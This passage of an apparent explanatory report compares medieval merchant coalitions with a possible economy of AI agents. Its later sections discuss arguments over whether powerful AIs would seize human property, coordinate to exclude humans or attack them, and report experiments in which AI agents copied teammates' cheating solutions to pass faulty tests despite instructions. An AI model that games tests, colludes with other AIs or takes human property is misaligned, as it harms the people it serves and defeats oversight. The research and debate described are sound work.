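This comparison assumes the merchant would have the same number of partners either way. If each partner is worth 20 to him, he will stop at 20 partners, because the next tie would cost 20.5. That leaves him with 400 − 200 = 200. Under rules he would clear 19 per partner, minus the 1,000, so he would need at least 64 partners to do better. If between 21 and 63 people want to trade with him, he therefore turns some away, however honest they are, and still has no reason to pay for rules. Those he turns away are in much the same position as the traders in Dixit's medium world.

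One lasting advantage of ties is that two partners can hold each other to anything they can both see, even if neither could prove it to a judge. Li's main example is Japan, where firms dealt with a few partners for decades. An association of Toyota's parts suppliers had about 156 members in 1973, and only three of them had left by 1984.

Personal business ties last partly because the partners have few alternatives. When a market opens, newcomers offer alternatives, and the old ties can weaken before a country has courts to replace them. Li thinks this gap made East Asian economies vulnerable to the financial crisis that began in 1997. Governments had opened their financial systems while lending still depended on personal ties, and foreign lenders could not see when those ties were failing. Li's explanation is plausible, but he also wrote it after the crisis, and he criticizes other explanations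 for relying on hindsight.

### How a network can spoil the open market

Kali (1999) argues in *Endogenous Business Networks* that because a network takes in honest traders, a larger share of those left in the open market are dishonest.

Suppose that 800 honest traders and 200 cheats meet at random. An honest trader gains 10 from an honest partner and loses 20 to a cheat, so he makes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on an average deal. Now suppose that 600 of the honest traders form a network and deal only with one another. Running the network costs each of them 5 a deal, so each makes 10 − 5 = 5. This leaves 200 honest traders and 200 cheats in the open market. An honest trader there would lose 5 on an average deal, so he stops trading.

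If everyone makes one deal, the honest traders' total earnings fall from 3,200 to 3,000, although every network member is better off. With more than 640 members, the total would exceed 3,200, but the honest outsiders would still earn nothing. This fits Kali's finding that networks are inefficient unless they are relatively large.

The network's members have not cheated these outsiders or broken any promise to them. The members even benefit from the damage, because it makes expulsion a stronger threat. An expelled member could once have earned 4 per deal in the open market, but now he could earn nothing there. Kali suggests that larger networks may be easier to enforce for this reason.

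### The Maghribis and the Genoese

Twelfth-century Genoese merchants traded in the same waters as the eleventh-century Maghribis, with similar ships and goods. Greif argues that the Genoese came to rely on courts because they did not expect one another to join in punishing cheats.

*On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories* traces the Maghribis' "collectivist" beliefs to the Muslim duty to right wrongs within the community and the Jewish idea that all the people of Israel are responsible for one another. As migrants, the Maghribis had also kept the social ties through which news spread. The paper links the "individualistic" beliefs of the Genoese to the Christian concern with personal salvation and to feudal obligations between individuals. Individuals, not clans, had founded Genoa's self-governing commune by contract. By the end of the twelfth century, the number of Genoese traders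 had grown from a few dozen to hundreds, and many families were new to the city, so traders could not easily learn about one another's conduct through gossip.

The Genoese also kept business secrets. When the Vivaldi brothers set out in 1291 to find a direct sea route to the Far East, their commercial agreements mentioned only destinations such as Majorca and the Byzantine Empire.

Yet a list of the Genoese trading in Constantinople in 1162 indicates that these merchants invested about 76 per cent of their capital through overseas agents, and that relatives handled only about 30 per cent of that money. Bilateral reputation alone could hardly have supported this, because an agent who stole a cargo could use it to become a merchant himself and hire agents on the same terms as the man he had robbed. To keep him honest, merchants would have had to pay him all the profit and part of the capital.

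Greif concludes that the Genoese needed courts. During the twelfth century they stopped making contracts with a handshake, developed a system for registering and enforcing them, and set up permanent courts. After 1194 the podestà, a governor hired from outside the city, and his judges largely controlled the law. Such courts can enforce contracts between people who have no friends in common. In Greif's account, Genoa's weaker group ties therefore helped produce institutions that strangers could use.

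The Genoese system also gave poorer men a chance to enter trade. Ansaldo Baialardo went abroad as a nobleman's agent between 1156 and 1158. He reinvested only his own earnings and built up 142 lire, more than three times the price of a house. In Greif's model, a coalition would have preferred an agent who already had goods to lose.

### The objection that the two groups were alike

Edwards and Ogilvie reject this cultural contrast. They argue that the Maghribis used courts much as European merchants did, and in the published version of their article they call the similarities "more striking than the differences". They add that Europeans also settled most disputes informally, under pressure from their social networks. Greif replies that both groups obviously had courts and reputations, and that the issue is how much they relied on each.

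Greif has good evidence that Maghribi traders seldom sued their overseas agents, but much less that the Genoese did not punish cheats collectively. He acknowledges that Genoa's records are not explicit about punishment, and that news of agents probably circulated within families and clans. The surviving sources also make the two groups look more different than they were, because most of the Genoese evidence comes from notaries' registers of legal contracts and most of the Maghribi evidence from private letters.

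Showing that beliefs caused the difference is even harder. The Genoese governed their own city, while the Maghribis managed their communal affairs but lived as a minority under other rulers. Whatever they believed, the Maghribis could not have built a court with the powers of Genoa's. Genoa also took part in collective reprisals until 1279, despite its supposed individualism. The Maghribis' trade ended late in the twelfth century because, according to Greif, political changes forced them to give it up, not because they had outgrown their reliance on reputation.

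### When communities and courts each prevail

Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, attribute the rise of courts to changes in what merchants traded and with whom. Like Dixit, they place traders on a circle. A community hears more about its own members, so it can police modest deals between similar people. A judge can make a cheat pay but knows less about the trade. Victims also do not sue over small sums. For example, if suing costs 10 and an honest plaintiff can prove his case only half the time, he will not sue for less than 20.

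Communities and courts therefore tend to protect different deals. Some deals may have protection from neither, because the partners are too far apart for gossip and the sum is too small for a lawsuit. An outsider with a small claim could easily be in this position.

Gossip can help deter cheating where courts are unreliable, since a cheat who might win his case still risks his reputation. But courts also make gossip less effective, because a merchant who can rely on a court to protect him may trade with someone he knows has cheated. The cheat then loses less by his bad reputation.

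Dixit's lecture notes show how better courts can even do harm. For example, two partners might each earn 10 dinars a year by trusting one another. Either could cheat once and take 30, after which they would deal only through formal contracts. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying honest is worth 100. If formal contracts would bring each partner 7 a year, cheating is worth 30 + 63 = 93, so both stay honest. If better courts raise the income from formal contracts to 8, cheating is worth 102 and trust breaks down. The partners then have to use formal contracts and each earn 8 a year instead of 10.

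Masten and Prüfer emphasize the role of larger ships in Europe's shift from reputation to public rules. The largest merchant ships of the early Middle Ages carried less than 75 tons. Capacity roughly doubled at the end of the twelfth century, and by 1600 some Mediterranean ships carried more than 1,000 tons. Cheaper transport made it worthwhile to carry grain and timber as well as silk and spices, and to call at many more ports. Merchants dealt increasingly with people outside their usual circles, and courts enforced those deals better than gossip did.

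In Asia, ships stayed smaller and much more trade had to go overland. Private order lasted longer there, even though large empires ruled much of China and India while European states were weak and divided. This is a good argument against the view that merchants rely on reputation only until a state becomes strong enough to run courts. English kings also had effective courts before they wanted to enforce private agreements. According to a legal treatise of about 1188, the royal court did not customarily protect them.

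The timing fits the Champagne fairs less well, because the counts' officials were already judging merchants there in the 1170s, before ships had become much larger. Masten and Prüfer also start from an older account of the law merchant that historians have since largely abandoned, though Masten and Prüfer acknowledge that there is little evidence for its use of ostracism.

The best support for this argument may be an example from Venice. In the thirteenth century, Venetians traded regularly with Egypt and used profit-sharing contracts, under which an agent could lie about how much he had made. Where trade was irregular, as with the Turkish emirates and with Egypt after 1291, they switched to fixed debts, which a court could enforce more easily. Since the merchants came from the same city, neither culture nor the strength of their state easily explains the difference.

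### Whether reputation can grow with trade

A simple calculation in Dixit's notes shows why gossip has trouble keeping up. If any two traders know each other with probability p, the chance that two particular traders out of n have an acquaintance in common is

1 − (1 − p²)ⁿ⁻²

If acquaintance were random, two traders in a group of 100 who each know about ten others would have a 63 per cent chance of sharing an acquaintance. With 1,000 traders who still know about ten each, the chance falls to under 10 per cent. In practice acquaintance is not random, and a few well-placed links can carry news much further, as in Bernstein's account of the Maghribis. The news still has to arrive accurately, and the person who receives it has to care about it.

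Traders can also create such links deliberately. *Two-Tier Market Institutions* (Dixit 2004) compares one central body that watches a whole market with local bodies that each watch part of it and share the names of cheats. Suppose that watching a market costs a tenth of the square of its size. One central body then spends 1,000 to watch a market of size 100. Ten local bodies, each watching a part of size 10, spend 100 in total, or 200 if each spends another 10 on exchanging news with a central office. If the market doubles in size, one central body spends 4,000. Fourteen local bodies spend only about 570, even if exchanging news then costs each of them 20 because the news has further to travel.

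The diamond exchanges do roughly this when they send one another the names of members who have not paid. This is fairly strong evidence that reputation can work across continents, though only among dealers admitted to an exchange. Dixit warns that a local body may favour its own trader over a foreigner, and suggests that a foreign observer attend its hearings.

Online ratings go further, because any buyer can complain and the next can read the complaint. On the auction site eBay, a stranger could affect a seller's reputation without knowing anyone influential. Easy communication largely solved the problem of sharing information among so many people, but it didn't ensure that the information was accurate. Meg Whitman, who then ran the company, said in 2001 that eBay had expected problems such as fraud once its community was closer in size to New York than to a small town. Dixit reports that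 it had to adopt more formal methods of control. eBay is therefore good evidence that reputation can reach millions of strangers, but not that it can do so without a central authority.

Traders may also be able to win a stranger's trust before they have any record with him. *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* accepts that group punishment breaks down in large and varied populations, but argues that people can send signals that make them less socially distant, and discusses trade between groups in precolonial Africa. In *How Important is State Enforcement for Trade?*, Leeson used fifty years of data on 157 countries and found that state enforcement increased trade between them, but by less than one would expect if trade could not flourish without it. Private order may therefore have supported some of this trade, although the figures for trade between countries cannot show which private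 arrangements did so.

### Why a closed group might resist public rules

Public rules can increase trade overall and still hurt a group that benefits from being closed. A court that protected outsiders would let them hire a coalition's agents safely, which in Greif's model raises the wages members must pay their agents. Li adds that partners have reason to hide what they know about each other, so that rivals cannot take over the relationship. Public accounts would reveal this knowledge. Members who could trade safely elsewhere would also have less to fear from expulsion.

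There is less evidence that groups actually resist. New York's diamond club punished members who took their disputes to court, and Jewish leaders in Fustat discouraged the use of Muslim courts. But these groups were controlling their own members, not trying to deny outsiders a court. They also had other motives, such as secrecy for the diamond club and communal independence for the Fustat leaders. Guilds often kept competitors out, but a guild that did so could still want good courts for its own debts.

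Li points out that a taxpayer bears the full cost of his contribution to public rules, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Rules could therefore come late even if nobody opposed them, so a delay in setting up courts is not good evidence of resistance either.

Some members of a closed system may prefer public rules. Florence's richest merchants helped to end collective reprisals because they could borrow on their own reputations. English-style courts quickly undermined India's older tribunals in the late nineteenth century, according to Masten and Prüfer, and later attempts to revive those tribunals failed. The new courts could compel witnesses to appear and losers to pay, so a merchant with a good claim had reason to use them even if his caste's elders wanted to judge the case themselves.

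## Arguments over whether AI agents would exclude humans

Powerful AI agents might one day face a choice like the one India's merchants faced between public courts and a private order. They could rely on existing human property law, or maintain their own order in which a human's complaint has no effect. No group of AI agents has yet had the power to make this choice, so the debate relies on models, analogies and history.

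### Why AIs might leave human property alone

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that humans would be safer if AIs had the right to earn wages and hold property, because AIs would then have something to lose if property stopped being secure.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of property not owned by the federal government, or roughly $3,000 for every American living elsewhere. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. People work and invest less when they expect to lose what they earn, so even those who kept their own property would find less to buy.

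The Bolsheviks came close to testing this between 1918 and 1921, when they seized industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. The world war and the civil war must explain some of these declines, but Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years.

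Assadi expects many kinds of AI with different abilities. If the more capable ones seized human property once human work had lost its value, the least capable would have reason to oppose the seizure, because they would know that newer models would eventually make them obsolete too and leave them in the same position as the humans. This would hold whether or not they liked humans or traded with them. Humans could therefore be safe even if they lived entirely off their land and shares.

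Like Greif's model, this argument depends on what everyone expects of everyone else. Assadi calls secure property a focal point, an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to. He considers three alternatives: property rights for a single dominant AI, for AIs that coordinate far better than humans, or for AIs alone.

He accepts that a single AI able to do everything for itself would have no reason to spare anyone. Such an AI might emerge if AI software began to improve itself at a runaway pace. His personal estimate, from around the start of 2026, was a 5 to 10 per cent chance of such runaway improvement, and AI has advanced quickly since.

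### How rights change the game between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* but argue for it differently. They consider AIs that have different goals from humans and some chance of winning a fight against them. Under present law, an AI belongs to a company, which may delete or retrain it. An AI with unwanted goals can expect this however it behaves, so the threat of punishment does little to deter it.

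Without rights, the payoffs in their model are:

| | Humans leave AIs alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AIs leave humans alone | 3,000 each | AIs 0, humans 5,000 |
| AIs attack | AIs 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000. A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

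A right not to be deleted might not be enough to prevent an attack either, because humans could still force an AI to work for them. The AI would attack unless they left it more than 1,000. They would also have to keep more than 3,000 themselves, because otherwise they would do better to leave the AI alone, which would tempt it to attack. They could divide 5,000 by giving the AI 1,500 and keeping 3,500, but no division of 3,999 meets both conditions.

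Contracts can do better because they create new wealth. In the model, each side earns 3 from every deal, and they can keep dealing as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each has earned 5,001, more than a successful surprise attack would bring. AIs would also need property rights, so they could keep their earnings, and the right to sue people who damaged them.

This sum ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more deals were needed, but if the future counts for too little, no number of deals is enough. If δ is the discount factor from one deal to the next, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the two sides would need at least 176 deals a year. AIs that trade many times a day could easily reach that number, but not the number needed if the prize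 for attacking were thousands of times larger.

Even if AIs have rights, humans and AIs will attack each other if each side expects the other to. If continued trade is worth 5,100 to an AI, a 10 per cent chance of a human attack would be enough to make striking first the better choice. If trade were worth 6,000, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant rights early, while doing so still requires a sacrifice and so signals that they mean to trade.

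Unlike Assadi's argument, Salib and Goldstein's depends on humans remaining useful. They think this is possible even if AIs become better at every task. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of legal work, so she pays an accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its machines, since people don't need such chips to live. But because people do need energy, an AI short of it would gain more by seizing the power supply, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument would then fail.

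AIs might also use their earnings to become so powerful that they could win a fight with little loss to themselves. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on duties, such as a duty for AIs not to improve their own abilities without human oversight.

### Why AIs might respect only one another's property

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that superhuman AIs would include humans in their order. They give their reasons in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of such AIs. The page does not mention Assadi but addresses the same argument. They argue that two AIs could agree not to take each other's things without a bargain, and would not need to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could do little to resist.

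An AI that robbed humans would not necessarily look like a thief to other AIs, just as nobody concludes that a farmer is a thief because he takes eggs from his hen. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. They are confident that the human residents would take over, though they could not say when.

Reputation would matter even less if AIs could check one another's honesty directly. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs might inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. Two AIs might also supervise the building of a third that both trusted. Humans could not join in, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

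If this is right, outsiders lose one of their better hopes, which is that insiders will treat the robbery of a stranger as a warning about the robber. The warning helps only someone unsure how the robber treats insiders, and an AI that had inspected the robber's mind would already know.

Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well. He points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. One side could hide a back door in a jointly built AI, and the other might lack the skill to find it. His argument about precedent would still apply even if inspection were perfect, because a weaker AI might find that a stronger one was entirely honest but intended to take the property of anyone who was no longer useful.

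To exclude humans, AIs would have to agree to honour only one another's claims, and trust one another not to change who is included. Yudkowsky and Soares think all AIs would strongly prefer this to honouring human claims. Assadi sees no reason for the division to be between humans and AIs rather than between alliances that each contain both. He thinks denying AIs rights would make a division between humans and AIs more likely, because slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people.

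### Whether weaker AIs would expect to be next

In the AXRP interview, Filan suggested that AIs could exclude only those who are not useful. Alaskans produce things, but humans in this future would not, so an AI that still did useful work might feel safe. Assadi replied that such an AI would not stay useful forever. Filan thought AIs might be easier to upgrade than humans, in which case some would never have to worry about that.

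Assadi answered that the strongest AIs still depend on others. Weaker AIs might respond to a seizure by refusing to work or demanding higher pay. This protects humans less the more they own. Suppose that weaker AIs earn 400 a year and demand 10 per cent more because their savings are no longer safe. That costs their employers 40 a year, worth 400 today with a discount factor of 0.9. The employers would therefore lose by seizing human property worth 100 but gain by seizing property worth 1,000. On this reasoning, humans would be most tempting to rob while they still owned most of the world. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, which would make what humans still own less tempting to seize.

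Filan also pointed out that the strongest AIs could delete weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, whereas the other states could not fill a conquered Alaska with copies of themselves. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy theirs first. Small models might also remain the best choice for simple jobs, in which case the conquerors would have to rebuild them.

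Both men drew comparisons with how strong groups treat weak ones. Assadi noted that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, although it can organize people and money in ways he could never match. But courts and police that Amazon does not control protect the ice cream seller, whereas AIs might control the courts and police. Filan pointed to pigs, which people kill without worrying that AIs might follow their example and kill people. Assadi replied that most people have never considered this possibility, whereas AIs would know that more capable AIs were coming.

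The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi. They had adopted modern farming and made treaties with the United States, but it still took their land under President Andrew Jackson. Assadi considers this irrational because it gave other tribes reason to distrust American offers and made the later wars worse. He may be right about these effects, but they did not protect the Cherokee.

One seizure can also make the next easier. Filan imagined each AI having a 0.5 per cent chance of starting one. With 100 such AIs acting independently, there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one would. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system. In the same AXRP interview, Assadi put the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at roughly 5 to 10 per cent with AI property rights, and perhaps twice that without them.

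### Copies of one model as a coalition

Many of these AIs might be copies, meaning separately running instances of one AI model with the same weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Copies might seem ideal members of a coalition like the one Greif described. Greif modeled merchants, so applying his conditions to copies is this report's inference, except where a writer is named.

Members of a coalition have to recognise one another. Medieval lenders identified a man from Siena by his lodgings and his scribe. Two copies of an AI model could compare their weights exactly if they had access to them, and Filan thinks AIs could also use training records to tell how alike they are. Without such access, one copy could only question the other and compare the answers with its own, and a different model might imitate those answers.

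Sharing news of cheats should be easier too. Thousands of copies could read the same warning within seconds, while a letter from Palermo took weeks. But a copy that loses money in a deal can warn the rest only if they share a memory or can send messages. A company that runs the copies could cut off either, which gives humans some control they would not have over a merchant's letters.

Punishment may not deter copies of the same AI. Greif's overseas agents stay honest because each wants his own future wages. If all the copies have one aim, such as earning money for the same owner, a copy that loses its post to another loses nothing that matters to that aim. It also has no reason to rob a fellow copy, since the money would only move from one part of the project to another. Such copies would not need a coalition to keep them honest with one another. Salib and Goldstein think that copies with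 identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise treat instances that work towards the same end as pieces of one AI.

Copies of an AI model with the same weights can still have different aims. If one negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, each could gain by misleading the other. The threat of lost business might keep them honest, but only if they expect to deal again. A copy that runs for a single task has no future business to lose, although its user may.

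A coalition also holds together only if members gain more inside it than they could outside. This condition is harder for copies to meet, because parties with different abilities gain most from trade. Copies could still benefit from differences in location, information or equipment, but another model or a human might have more to offer. But a group of copies that needed more workers could simply run more copies, whereas a merchant coalition had to find and train people. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs an unrestricted right to copy themselves. They warn that if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies, contract and property rights might no longer give it enough reason to remain peaceful.

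Copies with a shared aim are also a problem for Assadi's argument, since none of them would worry about becoming the others' next victim. The argument still works between different models, so it is strongest if many models have similar power and weakest if copies of one model dominate the economy.

### Blacklisting a whole model

Copies of an AI model are more exposed than merchants to each other's misconduct. If one copy defrauds a customer, he has reason to distrust all the others, because they might well have done the same in its place. Other customers could refuse to deal with that model at all. Suppose a copy can steal $1,000 and the model's future business is worth $1 million. The fraud loses money on average if it has more than one chance in a thousand of causing a complete boycott.

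Boycotting every copy of an AI model after one copy cheated someone would resemble the collective liability of medieval towns. The company behind the model would have reason to compensate the victim and retrain the model to win back customers. A boycott would also be easier to justify than reprisals against an innocent merchant, because one copy's fraud is evidence about the others. Salib and Goldstein propose only barring AIs that break the law from certain transactions, as a crooked lawyer loses his licence. Extending the ban to every copy is an inference from their proposal.

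A boycott of an AI model would deter fraud by one of its copies only if that copy, or whoever controls it, cared about the model's other business. Customers would also need an alternative model and a way to know which model had cheated them. The Leicester merchants at St Ives swore that Thomas Coventry was not one of them, and a company could similarly obscure the connection between copies by selling one model under several names. A boycott would also not deter AIs that no longer needed human customers.

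### How open an economy of AI agents would be

How much AI agents need human customers depends partly on how closely their economy is connected to the human one. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. The "permeability" of these markets is the extent to which developments inside them can affect the outside world, and vice versa. Agents in fully permeable, unplanned markets are in effect just taking part in the human economy, while fully sealed markets are of no use to humans.

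Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and fairly open AI economy to emerge by accident unless people intervene. They want barriers mainly to protect humans from its failures. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, automated trading programs appear to have set off a sudden market collapse. AI agents might have their own currency, with rules for exchanging it, so that a similar crash among them would do less damage elsewhere.

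The level of permeability results from many people's choices, so no single company or government can set it, and changing it requires people to act together. A firm that kept its AI agents behind a barrier might lose business to firms that did not, so each firm could wait for the others to move first. Tomašev and colleagues add that some separation might arise unplanned if humans and AIs found it difficult to do business with each other.

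Barriers could also weaken the incentives for peace. Salib and Goldstein's argument for peace depends on frequent trade between humans and AIs, and Assadi's depends on both holding property under the same law. A separate AI economy with its own currency and rules would make it easier for AIs to rob humans without shaking confidence in their own property. Regulators might have to choose between protecting against a crash, a fairly familiar danger, and protecting against expropriation, which is more speculative but could be much worse.

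An economy open to humans would not guarantee them fair treatment. AI agents might buy from humans every day and still ignore their complaints, just as a merchant coalition could ignore its customers' complaints. Many people would probably trade through their own AI agents, and Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A person with a weak assistant could be free to enter these markets and still get a worse deal in every trade.

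## Experiments on how AI agents treat one another and humans

Researchers can test parts of the argument about exclusion on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In 2025 and 2026 they studied whether AI agents shun cheats, favour AIs over humans, treat copies of themselves differently, and trade well for people. Most of these experiments involved one-off choices or assigned roles. None gave the agents property or a reputation that would outlast the experiment.

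### Gossip and shunning among AI agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether gossip could keep AI agents cooperating. In their donation game, a donor can give up a small benefit to give a recipient a larger one. Players swap roles each round and never meet the same partner twice, so a recipient cannot repay its donor. The researchers told each agent to maximize its own long-term payoff.

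Suppose that a donor gives up 1 unit and the recipient gains 5. In the next round, the donor will be a recipient and may get 5 if others know it was generous. If δ is the discount factor, giving is worthwhile when 5δ is at least 1, so δ must be at least 0.2. If nobody hears about the gift, the donor does better to keep everything.

In one version of the game, only the two partners knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient posted a public message about it in one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism.

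| Model | Donors that gave, without gossip | Donors that gave, with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Each figure is an average of only five runs, and results for the last three models varied a lot from run to run. But every model gave more with gossip, and six of the eight never gave anything without it.

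When the researchers added a player that never gave anything, the AI agents learned to shun it, giving it less and less as bad reports accumulated. In another test, two players refused to give, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary AI agents still earned more than these two, partly because they checked the gossip against their own experience. Gossip worked less well when the AI agents knew the game would end after a fixed number of rounds. In those games, the reasoning models mostly refused to give, as one would expect of a merchant on his last voyage.

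This is good evidence that AI agents can use multilateral reputation if somebody gives them a way to share news. Zhu and colleagues supplied that channel themselves and let every player post and read messages, so the game had no outsiders whose complaints the others might ignore. It also had no human players.

### Whether AI agents police cheating

A player in the donation game has a selfish reason to care how others behave, because it may need their help. Members of a team may care less about cheating when the victim is outside the team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. The agents ran on six commercial models, but about four-fifths used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

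The AI agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. They were instructed not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. Some cheated by writing a program that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test. In most of the experiments, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' solutions, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one.

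| What the AI agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest solutions | 4% |
| A teammate's cheating solution, accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate | 68% |
| A cheating solution that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheating solution and a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
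| An unlabelled cheating solution and the same warning | 20% |

These figures come from several experiments with gpt-5.6-luna. News of a fraud turns members of a merchant coalition against the cheat, but in these experiments it led most of the other agents to copy the cheat, even after they had read that the cheat was penalized.

Vaid suggests that the AI agents treated acceptance as permission, but they may also have copied the cheating solution because it showed them a method that worked. When Vaid merely told AI agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 among those that had an empty record and no such message. Some of the cheating therefore came from learning how the checks worked rather than from following the group.

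Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 AI agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. When honest AI agents said nothing, the share that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds. When honest AI agents posted warnings, the share reached 12 per cent. In a smaller test, 61 of 80 AI agents cheated after seeing one cheating solution, but 12 did so if a teammate had posted a warning and 2 did so if there were two warnings.

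Honest members can therefore restrain a group, especially if they speak up before the system accepts a cheating solution. But Vaid arranged these warnings, so they do not show that AI agents would warn others unprompted. There is some evidence that they might. Vaid describes a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents reported a cheat to their group but had no way to stop others from copying it.

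Results also differed between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheating solution and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Its behavior may not hold for related models or other tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheating far more often than one of OpenAI's models.

Unlike members of a merchant coalition, the AI agents in these teams could not dismiss a cheat or refuse to work with it, and they lost nothing by its cheating. The cheating harmed whoever wanted a working program. The agents were in much the same position as merchants who knew that a colleague was cheating the customs house, and most of the agents joined in.

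### Preference for text written by AI

To exclude humans, AI agents would have to treat them differently from AIs. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito et al., 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested whether language models favour items that an AI has described. The study paired a human's description with a language model's for each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models wrote the AI descriptions and then chose between the human and AI versions.

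Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reconstructed the results from 21,828 of these choices. On average, the models chose the AI-written version about 78 per cent of the time for products, 61 per cent for papers and 63 per cent for films. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time. Human judges chose those descriptions only 36 per cent of the time, so better writing does not easily explain the models' preference for them.

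Loyalty to one's own kind does not explain it well either. A model that favoured its own work should have preferred its own descriptions to those of the other four models. Żatuchin found an average difference of 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The study would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a business interest in the answer, but the data are public and anyone can check the calculation.

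In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang found that models preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones by humans or other models. The measured bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68 to 88 per cent and was stronger in larger models.

The wider research on whether models favour their own answers is mixed. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which 20 models judged pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. In another study, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, so models may be responding largely to familiar style rather than to who wrote the answer.

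If so, the barrier to humans is fairly low. A human seller could get the same advantage by asking a model to rewrite his description, whereas a Latin merchant could not have joined the Maghribis by changing the style of his letters. People who cannot or will not use AI are the most likely to lose. Laurito and colleagues warn that markets that rely heavily on AI could be unfair to human workers in this way.

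Choosing a product description is also very different from keeping a promise, but a few experiments have tested something closer to promise-keeping by having models play games against people. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reviews three of them. In one, a GPT model often cooperated with an anonymous human in a single prisoner's dilemma, although they would never meet again. In another, models and humans cooperated at high rates when the researchers had told the model to care about fairness. In the third, people treated the AI as an outsider, becoming less cooperative and fair once they knew that the other player was GPT.

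### Games against a copy

One might expect copies of the same AI model to cooperate especially well. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested how four models behaved in a 20-round public goods game when told that they were playing against themselves. In each round, a player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally.

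With two players, each point contributed to the pool gives both players 0.8 points. They end with 16 points each if both contribute everything and 10 each if neither contributes anything. But a player always gains 0.2 points by keeping a point, so a selfish player contributes nothing unless it hopes to influence the other's later choices.

In the first two studies, Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself, though no model ever played itself. They also told some models to put the common good first and others to maximize their own points. Each combination of instructions ran for 100 games.

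In the first study, telling a model that it was playing against itself changed its average contribution by up to about 4 points. Except for Llama, models told this tended to contribute less if they had been instructed to serve the common good and more if they had been instructed to be selfish. When the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models who the opponent was, the differences shrank, and GPT-4o and Claude mostly contributed less when told they were playing themselves.

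Only the third study used real copies, with four of the same model in each of 50 games. When instructed to serve the common good, Claude contributed up to about 2.5 points more if it was also told that its opponents were copies. When instructed to be selfish, Qwen3 also contributed more with this information, while Llama contributed less. GPT-4o showed no reliable difference.

Models can evidently respond to their opponent's name, but these results do not show consistent loyalty to copies. The selfish instructions gave each copy a separate aim, so the game did not test copies with a shared aim, which might cooperate without loyalty. The experiment also never presented an opponent as human, so it cannot show whether a model that was generous to its copies would have been less generous to people.

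### Protecting another model at the user's expense

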